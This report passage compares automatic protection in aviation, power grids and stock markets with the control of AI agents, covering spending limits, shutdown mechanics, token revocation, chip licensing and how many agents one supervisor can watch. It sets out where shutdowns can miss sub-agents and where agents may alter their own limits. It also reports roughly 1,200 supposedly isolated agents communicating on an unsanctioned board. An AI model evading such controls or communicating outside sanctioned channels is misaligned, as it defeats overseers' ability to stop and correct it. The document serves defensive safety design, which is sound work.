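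Its designers set three priorities, in order: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. Collision prevention comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, when an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. Pilots can also override it, while reactor operators can't cancel a correct trip.

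In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive at more than 600 knots. The aircraft's automatic protection system pulled it out of the dive, and the pilot regained consciousness and survived. The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credit the system with saving at least 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. Such counts depend on a judgement about what would have happened without the system, but there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive.

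The problem suits automation unusually well because software can calculate how close the hazard is, and nearly every emergency has the same remedy. However, the system can't save an aircraft that is too badly damaged to pull up.

### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. Each side of the aircraft had a sensor for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

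Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018. According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down, although the aircraft was in no danger of stalling. The crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. A false sensor reading set off MCAS again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 157 people died.

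MCAS lacked the voting that prevents one bad reading from tripping a reactor. It also depended on fast human correction, because Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and counter it within seconds. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised that assessment for leaving out how pilots would react to several alerts at once. ONR's 30-minute rule exists because people make more mistakes in those conditions.

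Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. The comparison can't show which sensor is wrong, but that doesn't matter here because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. Reactor protection systems are designed to do the opposite and shut the plant down when they lose information. The right default depends on which mistake does more damage. A needless reactor shutdown is expensive, but needlessly pushing an aircraft's nose down can kill everyone on board.

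### The Iberian blackout

Protection can also fail when every device does roughly what its owner intended. On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European electricity grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel. The panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations, poor control of voltage, and generators that disconnected when the voltage rose. Its briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), give the sequence:

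| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of continental Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

High voltage can damage a generator's equipment, so a device disconnects the generator when the voltage passes a limit. But many of the generators that disconnected had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing useful work. Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage for the remaining generators, and more of them disconnected.

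Two faults in the settings made this worse. Spain allowed its main transmission lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before generators began to disconnect. The panel also found that many protection settings departed from the official requirements or didn't suit the grid's needs.

Operators had coils, called shunt reactors, that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to connect them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest. Both countries also had an automatic defence that cuts off some customers when power is short. It worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse, because the problem was excessive voltage.

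Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the grid had passed the operators' standard security checks that morning, which test whether it can survive the loss of any single component. These checks are much less informative about what happens when one rise in voltage triggers many devices at once. Disconnection was a safe state for a single solar farm, but the disconnection of many within seconds was part of the hazard to the grid.

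### Conditions for automatic protection

These cases suggest five conditions that an automatic protection system has to meet:

- a hazard that a device can measure early enough;
- a known safe state, for the wider system as well as the protected part;
- a backup strong enough to reach that state from the point where it takes over;
- independence from the system it protects against;
- regular testing.

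US nuclear regulations address similar issues. Their design criteria, published online in the eCFR, have separate headings for protection systems' reliability and testability, independence, failure modes, and separation from ordinary control systems. MCAS's measurements were unreliable because it relied on one sensor. The Iberian devices measured voltage correctly but put their owners' equipment into a state that was unsafe for everyone else.

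### What a device can measure about an AI agent

The structure of AI agents gives engineers a convenient place for protective devices. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, explain that a language model doesn't act directly. Ordinary software around it, called a harness, turns the model's output into actions and returns the results. A device placed between the harness and the outside world can inspect each action before it takes effect. How much this helps depends on the harm:

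| Possible harm | What a device can measure | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payments | Amount and recipient | Refuse the payment |
| Mass deletion | Number of records and age of the last backup | Refuse and suspend write access |
| Data leaks | Destination and volume of traffic | Block the connection |
| Manipulative persuasion | Number of messages, but not their effect on readers | No clear trigger |
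| Flawed research | Whether the code runs, but not whether the conclusion is true | No clear trigger |

ONR's draft principles allow a protection system to use an indirect measurement if it has a known relationship with the hazard. The number of messages an agent sends has no such relationship with how badly it misleads people. Reid and colleagues similarly note that agents work well in software, where a program can check much of their output and errors surface quickly, while legal work needs assessment by a qualified practitioner. A flawed scientific paper may look like a sound one until somebody repeats the experiment. Another AI model could score the messages or the paper, but unlike a pressure reading, its score would be a judgement with an unknown error rate.

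A limit can fail because it measures the wrong thing, even if the measurement is exact. If each agent can spend $1,000 a day, two hundred agents can spend $200,000 a day, so a company can add a limit for the whole fleet. An agent could also leak a small but valuable secret without exceeding any limit on traffic volume. To protect secrets, it is better to restrict which files the agent can read and which addresses it can contact.

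A company could easily copy the moving limit on reactor power to control an AI agent's spending. The limit would fall automatically whenever the agent's normal spending fell, and only a person could raise it. A sudden burst of payments would then hit a limit close to the agent's recent spending, rather than one set for its busiest day of the year.

### Safe states and strong backups for agents

For many agents, the safe state is to do nothing. A purchasing agent that stops on Friday evening can usually wait until Monday, so its grace period is longer than a reactor's. Other agents are harder to stop safely. One that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave half the records in each place, and one that manages a hospital's supplies can't stay idle for long. Designers can sometimes create a safe state by having the agent work on a copy, which replaces the original only when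 the job is complete.

A system may also need support to stay in a safe state after reaching it. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then cut the power for cooling and three cores melted. Suspending an AI agent's account could similarly stop tasks that need to keep running, such as renewing a security certificate or keeping a backup up to date.

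The Iberian case is a warning for companies that run many agents with identical limits. If a fault made every agent's network traffic look suspicious, and every device responded by suspending its agent's account, the agents repairing the fault would stop too. A company can reduce this risk by suspending agents in stages or by testing what happens when they all stop at once.

Whether a backup is strong enough depends mainly on when it acts. Refusing a payment takes the same effort whether it is for $10 or $10 million, but cleaning up afterwards can exceed any fixed capacity. In the earlier example of copies that double every ten minutes, an automatic system that shuts down five a minute can stop the growth only if it starts before there are about 72 copies. A leaked secret can't be recovered once an outsider has read it, so only blocking the transfer would help.

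### Keeping the protection separate and testing it

Reactor designers keep protection separate from ordinary control so that one fault can't disable both. In the Combustion Engineering reactors that the NRC's 2008 manual describes, the two systems use different sensors. In Westinghouse plants they share some signals, but an isolating amplifier lets those signals pass only from the protection system to the control system. An AI company could similarly let an agent read how much of its budget remains but keep the limit on a system that the agent can't change.

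Coding agents inside AI companies are a difficult case because their job may include changing the infrastructure that limits them. Carlucci and colleagues describe several defences in public documents, including lists of commands that agents may run without approval, sandboxes, limits on outgoing traffic, and automated tests that flag changes to security settings. They don't assume that the sandboxes cover everything, and they found that public documents rarely name who writes the rules these controls enforce. Reviewers may approve a hundred small exceptions one at a time without anyone noticing how much the exceptions together have loosened the limits.

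ONR compares a true safety system to the net under a tightrope walker, which someone could take away without affecting a normal walk. By that standard, a spending limit that stops an agent every afternoon is part of the company's ordinary budgeting, not a safety system. If the limit fails, the agent will overspend the same day, so the company needs a second, higher limit as protection.

A protection system may go unused for years, so people have to test it to know that it works. Technicians test a Westinghouse reactor's protection system while the plant runs, in overlapping stages from the sensors to the breakers. Under the NRC's limits for the Cook plant, staff must measure how fast the control rods drop at least every 18 months, and again after any maintenance that could affect the result. Real trips also provide evidence of whether the system works, and the rules in the eCFR generally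 require US plants to report an unplanned trip of a running reactor within four hours.

Companies can run comparable tests on agents at little cost by sending a harmless but forbidden request, such as a one-cent payment to an unapproved account, through the same path that the agent uses and checking that the device refuses it and raises an alarm. They should repeat the tests whenever they change the model, because a limit that held an earlier agent may not hold one that can write better code. Carlucci and colleagues similarly require safeguards to match the deployed model's actual capabilities at all times.

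## Stopping a fast system: trading halts and AI shutdown

A company that wants to stop a fleet of AI agents has to deal with many programs that react to one another, unlike a reactor trip, which has to make only one process safe. Stopping some of the agents can change what the rest do. Stock exchanges have long experience with this problem, because computer programs do much of the trading and sometimes all of them have to be halted at once.

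### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then largely recovered, all in little more than half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash and reported their findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

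1. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed for 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute and ignored price and time.
2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.
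3. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.
4. The futures exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to rise.

The firms that normally absorb a burst of selling had too little capacity for this one. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every trading account in the E-mini and found that these firms' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. Like Stein's controller with limited power, the firms could steady the market only while the imbalance was small.

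The software paused trading because it predicted that a chain of automatic orders would move the price by more than six index points, which was then about half a percent. During such a pause, it stops matching buyers with sellers, but traders can still enter, change and cancel orders. An auction then sets a new starting price. The exchange therefore stopped transactions but left the traders' programs running. Those programs had plenty of time to send new orders during the five-second pause, which was too short for a person to work out what had happened.

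CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause brought in the missing orders and so led to the recovery. The timing supports this, but the company was judging its own device, and nobody can know whether buyers would have returned without the pause. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of the regulators' advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might not be enough after major news.

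The pause applied only to the E-mini. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising. In the stock market, there were almost no buyers for many automatic sell orders, even after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

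Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of US share trading, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because nothing stopped its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades, which left Power Peg unable to detect when it had filled an order, and Knight did not retest it. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, so on the eighth server the setting switched on Power Peg instead of the new code.

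When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own.

Starting at 8:01 am, before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When trading opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from. The monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The server stayed connected to the market while engineers looked for the cause. In trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working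 correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any automatic control. Averaged over the 45 minutes, the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a control that enforced the limit would have acted within the first second or so. Knight knew how to build one, because it already had automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies. The SEC also criticised the lack of guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system. Staff tried to diagnose the fault before disconnecting the system, while Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute.

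### The new rules

In June 2010, after the flash crash, the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 stock whose price moved sharply within five minutes. By June 2011 the pause covered all listed stocks. It began only after a trade at an extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could set it off. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes two changes that took effect in 2013. One replaced the pause with a rule that blocks trades outside a price band, and the other revised the market-wide halts.

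| Control | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price band on one stock | The price reaches the edge of the band and does not move back within 15 seconds | Five-minute pause in that stock |
| Market-wide halt, levels 1 and 2 | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close, before 3:25 pm | 15-minute halt in all stocks |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | The S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
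| Pre-trade risk limit | An order looks erroneous or would take a broker or customer over a preset limit | The broker blocks the order |

The band follows the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. With a 5% band, a stock that has averaged $50 can trade between $47.50 and $52.50. The market-wide halts previously required a 10% fall in a different index, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and the flash crash was not broad enough to trigger them.

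The SEC adopted the rule on pre-trade limits in November 2010, almost two years before Knight's loss. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. But it had mainly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked, and had not considered what would happen if the order-sending software failed.

### August 2015 and March 2020

The price bands were severely tested on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower after falls in Asia. In the first 15 minutes, more than 20% of S&P 500 companies hit lows at least 10% below their previous close, according to the SEC study quoted in The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like a share. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* gives an estimate of more than 1,000 pauses in these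 funds that morning, about 85% of the day's halts.

In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy attribute the pauses to a surge in trading volume combined with a shortage of traders willing to take the other side. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held. Traders normally close such gaps by buying the fund and selling the shares it holds, which is hard to do while trading in either is halted. ICI, the fund industry's association, also blamed the way trading restarted, pointing out in *Traders, Start Your Engines* that exchanges had no common rules for reopening a stock after a pause.

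Restarting went better in March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 triggered the 7% market-wide halt on four days. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that the exchanges stopped trading in all 9,000-plus securities on time, and that every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices became less erratic soon after trading resumed. The working group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm, though its members came from the exchanges and large trading firms that had designed or used the system.

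Other researchers are less sure. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that volatility rose immediately after reopening, but that the halts encouraged buying of the worst-hit stocks and helped on balance. According to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the finance professor Hui Chen saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working before the halts and thinks it would probably have coped without them. On three of the four days, the index closed down by more than the 7% that had triggered the halt. Prices recovered after the flash crash because nothing had happened to justify the fall, but a pause could not undo the bad news behind the falls in March 2020.

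### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide trading halt on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended trading for the day. Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* gives the times of the halts that followed. On the first day, the 5% halt began at 1:12 pm, and the market closed at 1:33 pm after about six more minutes of trading. On 7 January, the first halt began at about 9:42 am, and the market closed for the day at around 10. The regulator suspended the system that night.

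According to Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the regulator said the halts were not the main cause of the slump but had a "magnet effect". Investors hurried to sell before the next halt could lock them in, and their selling brought that halt closer. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) said the trigger levels were too low and too close together. China's were two percentage points apart, whereas the first two American levels are six points apart. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and slowed its adjustment to new information.

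*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains the effect with a mathematical model. Investors can't reduce their risk during a halt if more bad news arrives. As a halt becomes more likely, they become less willing to hold shares, so the price has to fall further to attract buyers. In US futures data from 2013 to 2020, volatility rose faster and faster as the market approached a trigger, which fits the model. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, since a market that has just fallen 6% would be volatile even without a halt ahead. But it suggests that a tight limit can make a system less stable if participants can see the limit and gain by acting before it takes effect.

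### What an AI shutdown has to reach

An exchange can stop trading without finding the traders, because every trade passes through its matching software. A company has the same advantage if its agents can act only through one gateway. It can block their actions there almost at once and investigate while the models are still running. Without a gateway, it has to stop several things separately, and the times below are rough estimates for a well-prepared company:

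| Target | How to stop it | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Running process | Order the operating system to end it | Under a second to about 30 seconds |
| Sub-agents, which the agent has started to do parts of its task | End each one, wherever it runs | Seconds, if the company has a complete list |
| Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens | Revoke them | Seconds to more than an hour |
| Computing power | Shut down the machines or cut their electricity | Seconds to minutes |
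| Copies of the model | Delete the files from every machine | Minutes for known copies, no limit for unknown ones |

Ending a process is quick, but other software may restart it. Companies often run services under a manager such as Kubernetes, which automatically replaces a program that stops. The operator has to set the number of copies the manager maintains to zero, as well as end the ones that are running. Programs that the agent started or scheduled can also run after the agent has stopped.

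The number of sub-agents matters because a shutdown has to reach all of them. Suppose a stop command works on each agent 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will miss at least one agent 18% of the time in a group of twenty and 87% of the time in a group of two hundred. A missed agent that can copy itself could soon undo the shutdown. The company therefore has to check which agents are still active and repeat the command.

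Revoking an agent's credentials can take longer than stopping its processes. Many services accept an access token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. In Microsoft's identity service, tokens last between 60 and 90 minutes by default, although some applications can reject a revoked token much sooner. A sub-agent that survives a shutdown could therefore keep deleting records for an hour or more. Tokens that expire sooner reduce this delay, but agents then depend on the service that renews them.

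Cutting the electricity also stops everything else on the same machines. Disconnecting the building from the grid isn't enough to cut it, because data centres have backup batteries and generators. If the agent uses a model on a developer's servers, the developer can target that agent alone by refusing its next request. The agent then can't choose another action unless its harness can switch to a different model.

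A company can do most of this alone only if it governs every agent involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish that case from shared platforms, where several organisations agree on common rules but none can act on all the agents, and from the open internet, where no central authority exists. Even good cooperation can add delay, as it did in the March 2020 trading halts. The futures exchange did not receive the stock markets' automatic halt messages, so its staff waited for an announcement on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand. That took about a minute, during which traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts. Someone also needs the legal power to order a shutdown. All of these times apply only if the agent does not resist.

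### Why nobody can recall released weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. They are stored as ordinary files, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about 19 minutes.

When a developer publishes weights, users download them to machines that the developer can't see or control. The developer can remove the original file and withdraw the licence, but a copy on a disconnected computer still works. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted them publicly within about two weeks, and copies kept circulating after Meta asked websites to remove them. Developers therefore have to decide before release whether to prevent a model's spread. Afterwards, the remaining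 options are to restrict the hardware it runs on or to defend the systems it might attack.

### Chips that need permission to run

Some researchers propose building a shutdown mechanism into the specialised chips that train and run large models. In 2024 James Petrie published a design called offline licensing, in which a regulator issues a digitally signed licence that allows a particular chip to do a set amount of work. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works, and disables itself when the licence runs out. The regulator can therefore stop a group of chips by no longer issuing licences, without having to find the chips or send them a command.

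Petrie estimated that a software update might let some existing chips support a basic version within a year, because they already have the necessary security features. He acknowledged that people with physical access could tamper with the chips, though doing this reliably to thousands of them might be difficult and expensive.

Licences also create a trade-off between stopping quickly and staying reliable. With a licence that lasts 30 days in normal use, a chip could run for up to 30 more days after the regulator decided to stop it. This would be far too slow to stop a runaway agent, although it might help against an unauthorised training project that takes months. A one-hour licence would stop the chip much sooner, but if the licensing system failed for more than an hour, every chip that depended on it would stop too.

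The mechanism also doesn't cover older chips that lack the security features, or hardware outside the rules. The 70-billion-weight model, compressed to half a byte per weight, takes up 35 gigabytes and can run on a well-equipped laptop. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, objected in 2025 that built-in kill switches would give hackers and hostile governments a way to disable important systems. A licensing scheme would have to protect its signing keys from theft and from misuse by their holders. Governments may also refuse to rely on chips whose licenses a foreign regulator can let expire.

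### When stopping costs too much

A working switch helps only if someone is willing to use it. Suppose that an alarm has a probability *p* of being correct, that stopping the system would then prevent a loss *L*, and that stopping costs *C* whether or not the alarm is correct. An owner who weighs only expected losses will stop the system when

*p* > *C*/*L*

A company can become less willing to shut down an AI agent as it grows more dependent on it, even if the switch and the alarm stay the same. If a faulty purchasing agent can lose a company $1 million and a day's shutdown costs $10,000, the company should stop the agent when it is more than 1% sure that something is wrong. Two years later, the staff who used to do the purchasing may have left, and the company's factories may rely on the agent for hourly deliveries. If a shutdown now costs $500,000, the company will wait until it is more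 than 50% sure. If a shutdown costs more than $1 million, the company won't stop the agent even when it is certain of the fault.

The threshold rises further if other people bear part of the loss. Knight's trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%, so other investors paid the wrong price too. An owner who bears only half the loss, and ignores the rest, will need to be twice as sure before stopping.

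Society can become dependent in the same way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed procedures. The outage was unplanned, but it gives an idea of the disruption a government would have to weigh before ordering the shutdown of an equally widespread AI system.

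Designers can keep *C* low by making smaller stops possible, as the price bands do when they pause one stock instead of the whole market. They can also keep a simpler system or trained staff ready to take over urgent work. Rehearsals help show whether these arrangements work. The US markets test their market-wide halts four times a year, and preparations for a 2019 test revealed that exchanges had different plans for reopening the day after a full closure. The exchanges agreed on a common procedure in March 2020. A company could switch off its agents for an afternoon every few months and have people do the essential work by hand, which would keep them in practice and give the company an estimate of *C*.

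## What human supervisors can do, and how many systems each can watch

A company can find out whether its staff can still do the work by switching off its agents for an afternoon. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to expect their skills to decline. The paper was about people who run industrial plants, but much of it applies to anyone who watches a machine and has to step in when it goes wrong.

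### The ironies of automation

Designers automate the parts of a job that they understand well enough to automate, and leave the rest to the operator. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that people are badly suited to both duties. The cases left to the operator are rare and difficult, and an operator who seldom controls the plant by hand loses the skill to deal with them. Even an experienced operator may lose that skill after a few years of watching.

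Automation can also hide a fault. A controller that keeps opening a valve to make up for a leak will keep the readings normal until the valve is fully open. The operator then takes over a plant that is already in trouble. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

One of Bainbridge's arguments applies to fast AI. If a computer decides faster than people can, or weighs more factors than they can follow, an operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She called this an impossible task, since designers had brought in the computer because they thought human judgement wasn't good enough.

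Later studies support her claim about skills, though some skills fade more than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument. If software engineers are like pilots, those who supervise coding agents will still be able to write code but will get slower at working out why a large system has failed.

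A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop.

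### Attention, trust and taking over

Watching is hard even for people who have kept their skills. In experiments published in 1948, Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed submarines towards the end of a watch. His volunteers watched a pointer that moved one step a second around a blank clock face, and had to press a key when it jumped two steps. The pointer made 12 of these double jumps every half hour. The volunteers missed about 16% of them in the first half hour and about 26% in the second.

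People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, much as a baggage screener searches for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Someone reviewing an AI agent's commands is much closer to the second situation, since nearly all the commands are harmless.

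People are more likely to miss a machine's errors when it has a good record. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers did two tasks by hand in a flight simulation while automation monitored the engine gauges for faults. The volunteers caught about a third of the faults the automation missed when its reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of these faults, so competing work seems to matter as well as trust.

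Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) also tested what people do when automation gives wrong advice. Students in a simulated cockpit followed it about 65% of the time, even though gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

Drivers of partly automated cars have to regain attention and control within seconds. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds. But in many of those studies, drivers faced an emergency and researchers timed their first reaction. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) instead asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at 70 miles per hour when nothing was wrong. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. In another simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle after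 drivers took over.

If a designer allows only the average time drivers need to take back control, the slowest drivers won't have enough. Even quick drivers may have their hands on the wheel before they understand what is happening on the road. An engineer called by an alarm to check a coding agent that has worked unattended for six hours has far more to catch up on than a driver does.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

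The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them and recommends or starts an attack. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border detected a British Tornado returning to base. The software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and therefore as a threat to the battery. The system requested a coded identification signal and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both of the Tornado's crew died.

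The inquiry found that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little information about what else was in the air.

The second case left even less time. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), on 2 April the Patriot software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The system was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby and couldn't fire. An officer ordered the launchers made ready in case the threat was real, and the system fired at once. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

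The crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute to decide whether to fire. That was too short to gather evidence from outside the battery's own software, so they had to rely on the classification they were supposed to check.

The operators' task was also harder because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. A 2005 US Defense Science Board review counted about 41,000 coalition flights, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. Software that wrongly flagged only one flight in 4,500 would have produced about nine false alarms, as many as the missiles engaged. The review recommended involving operators more, but that would help only if they also had better information.

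Armed forces now plan to use AI agents in similar work. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) describe a US programme called Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options. They warn that agents that delegate to other agents raise the pace of events, leaving operators less time to intervene and more to supervise. After reviewing 240 testing practices, they conclude that having an operator present doesn't by itself establish human oversight. They leave how to test that oversight to later research.

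### Approving each action or holding a veto

The crew that fired on the Tornado had to approve the launch, while the system that hit the F/A-18 needed no further approval once its launchers were ready. Engineers call the first arrangement "human in the loop", where the system acts only after a person approves, and the second "human on the loop", where it acts unless a person stops it.

The difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto matters most when the supervisor is slow, busy or asleep. An agent that needs approval waits, which delays the work, but one subject only to a veto carries on and may do much more harm than a delay would. A veto is therefore useful only if the supervisor can notice a problem and respond within the time budget. For an action such as deleting a database, only prior approval or an automatic block is early enough.

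Approving every action takes up a supervisor's time, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. The agent deals with dozens of items an hour, so if she approves every reply, she loses most of the time it was supposed to save. If she reviews only general patterns, she may find out that it has revealed unpublished work only after the email has gone.

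The amount to review is growing too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Someone who spent an hour a day reviewing a colleague's code would need a full working day to review eight times as much with the same care, because people still can't process more than some tens of bits per second.

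### The fan-out formula

In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied how people control robots, proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can handle. It works equally well for AI agents. Suppose an agent can run for a time *U* before it needs attention, and each check takes a time *A*. While one agent runs, the supervisor can check *U*/*A* others, so the total is

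systems per supervisor = *U*/*A* + 1

With 20 minutes unattended and 2 minutes per check, one person can watch 11 agents. The last column below applies the formula to 1,200 agents, rounding down the number that each person can watch:

| Unattended time | Time per check | Agents per person | People needed for 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 11 | 110 |
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 | 240 |
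| 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 3 | 400 |
| 60 minutes | 2 minutes | 31 | 39 |

A group of 1,200 agents is realistic. METR (2026) found that roughly that many, meant to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board around the time of an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. All 110 people would have to be on duty at once, so a company would need about 460 people working 40-hour weeks to cover every hour of the week, plus more to allow for holidays and illness.

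The formula also leaves the supervisor no slack. Eleven checks of 2 minutes fill the whole 22-minute cycle, so anything unexpected makes the next check late. If each agent raises one alarm at a random time in an eight-hour day, and each alarm takes 10 minutes to deal with, there is a 19% chance that another agent raises an alarm before the supervisor has finished with the first. If a shared fault sets off all 11 alarms at once, the last agent waits 100 minutes, which would use up the whole time budget in the earlier example of harm that doubles every ten minutes.

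Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) added such delays to the formula in simulations of people controlling several drones. The delays included the time drones spent in a queue, the time operators needed to reorient themselves, and the time before an operator noticed that a drone needed help. The estimated number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%. It fell by 20% even when the drones ran largely by themselves and operators stepped in only for exceptions. If the larger reduction applied to AI agents, one person could watch fewer than four instead of 11, and 1,200 agents would need more than 300 people.

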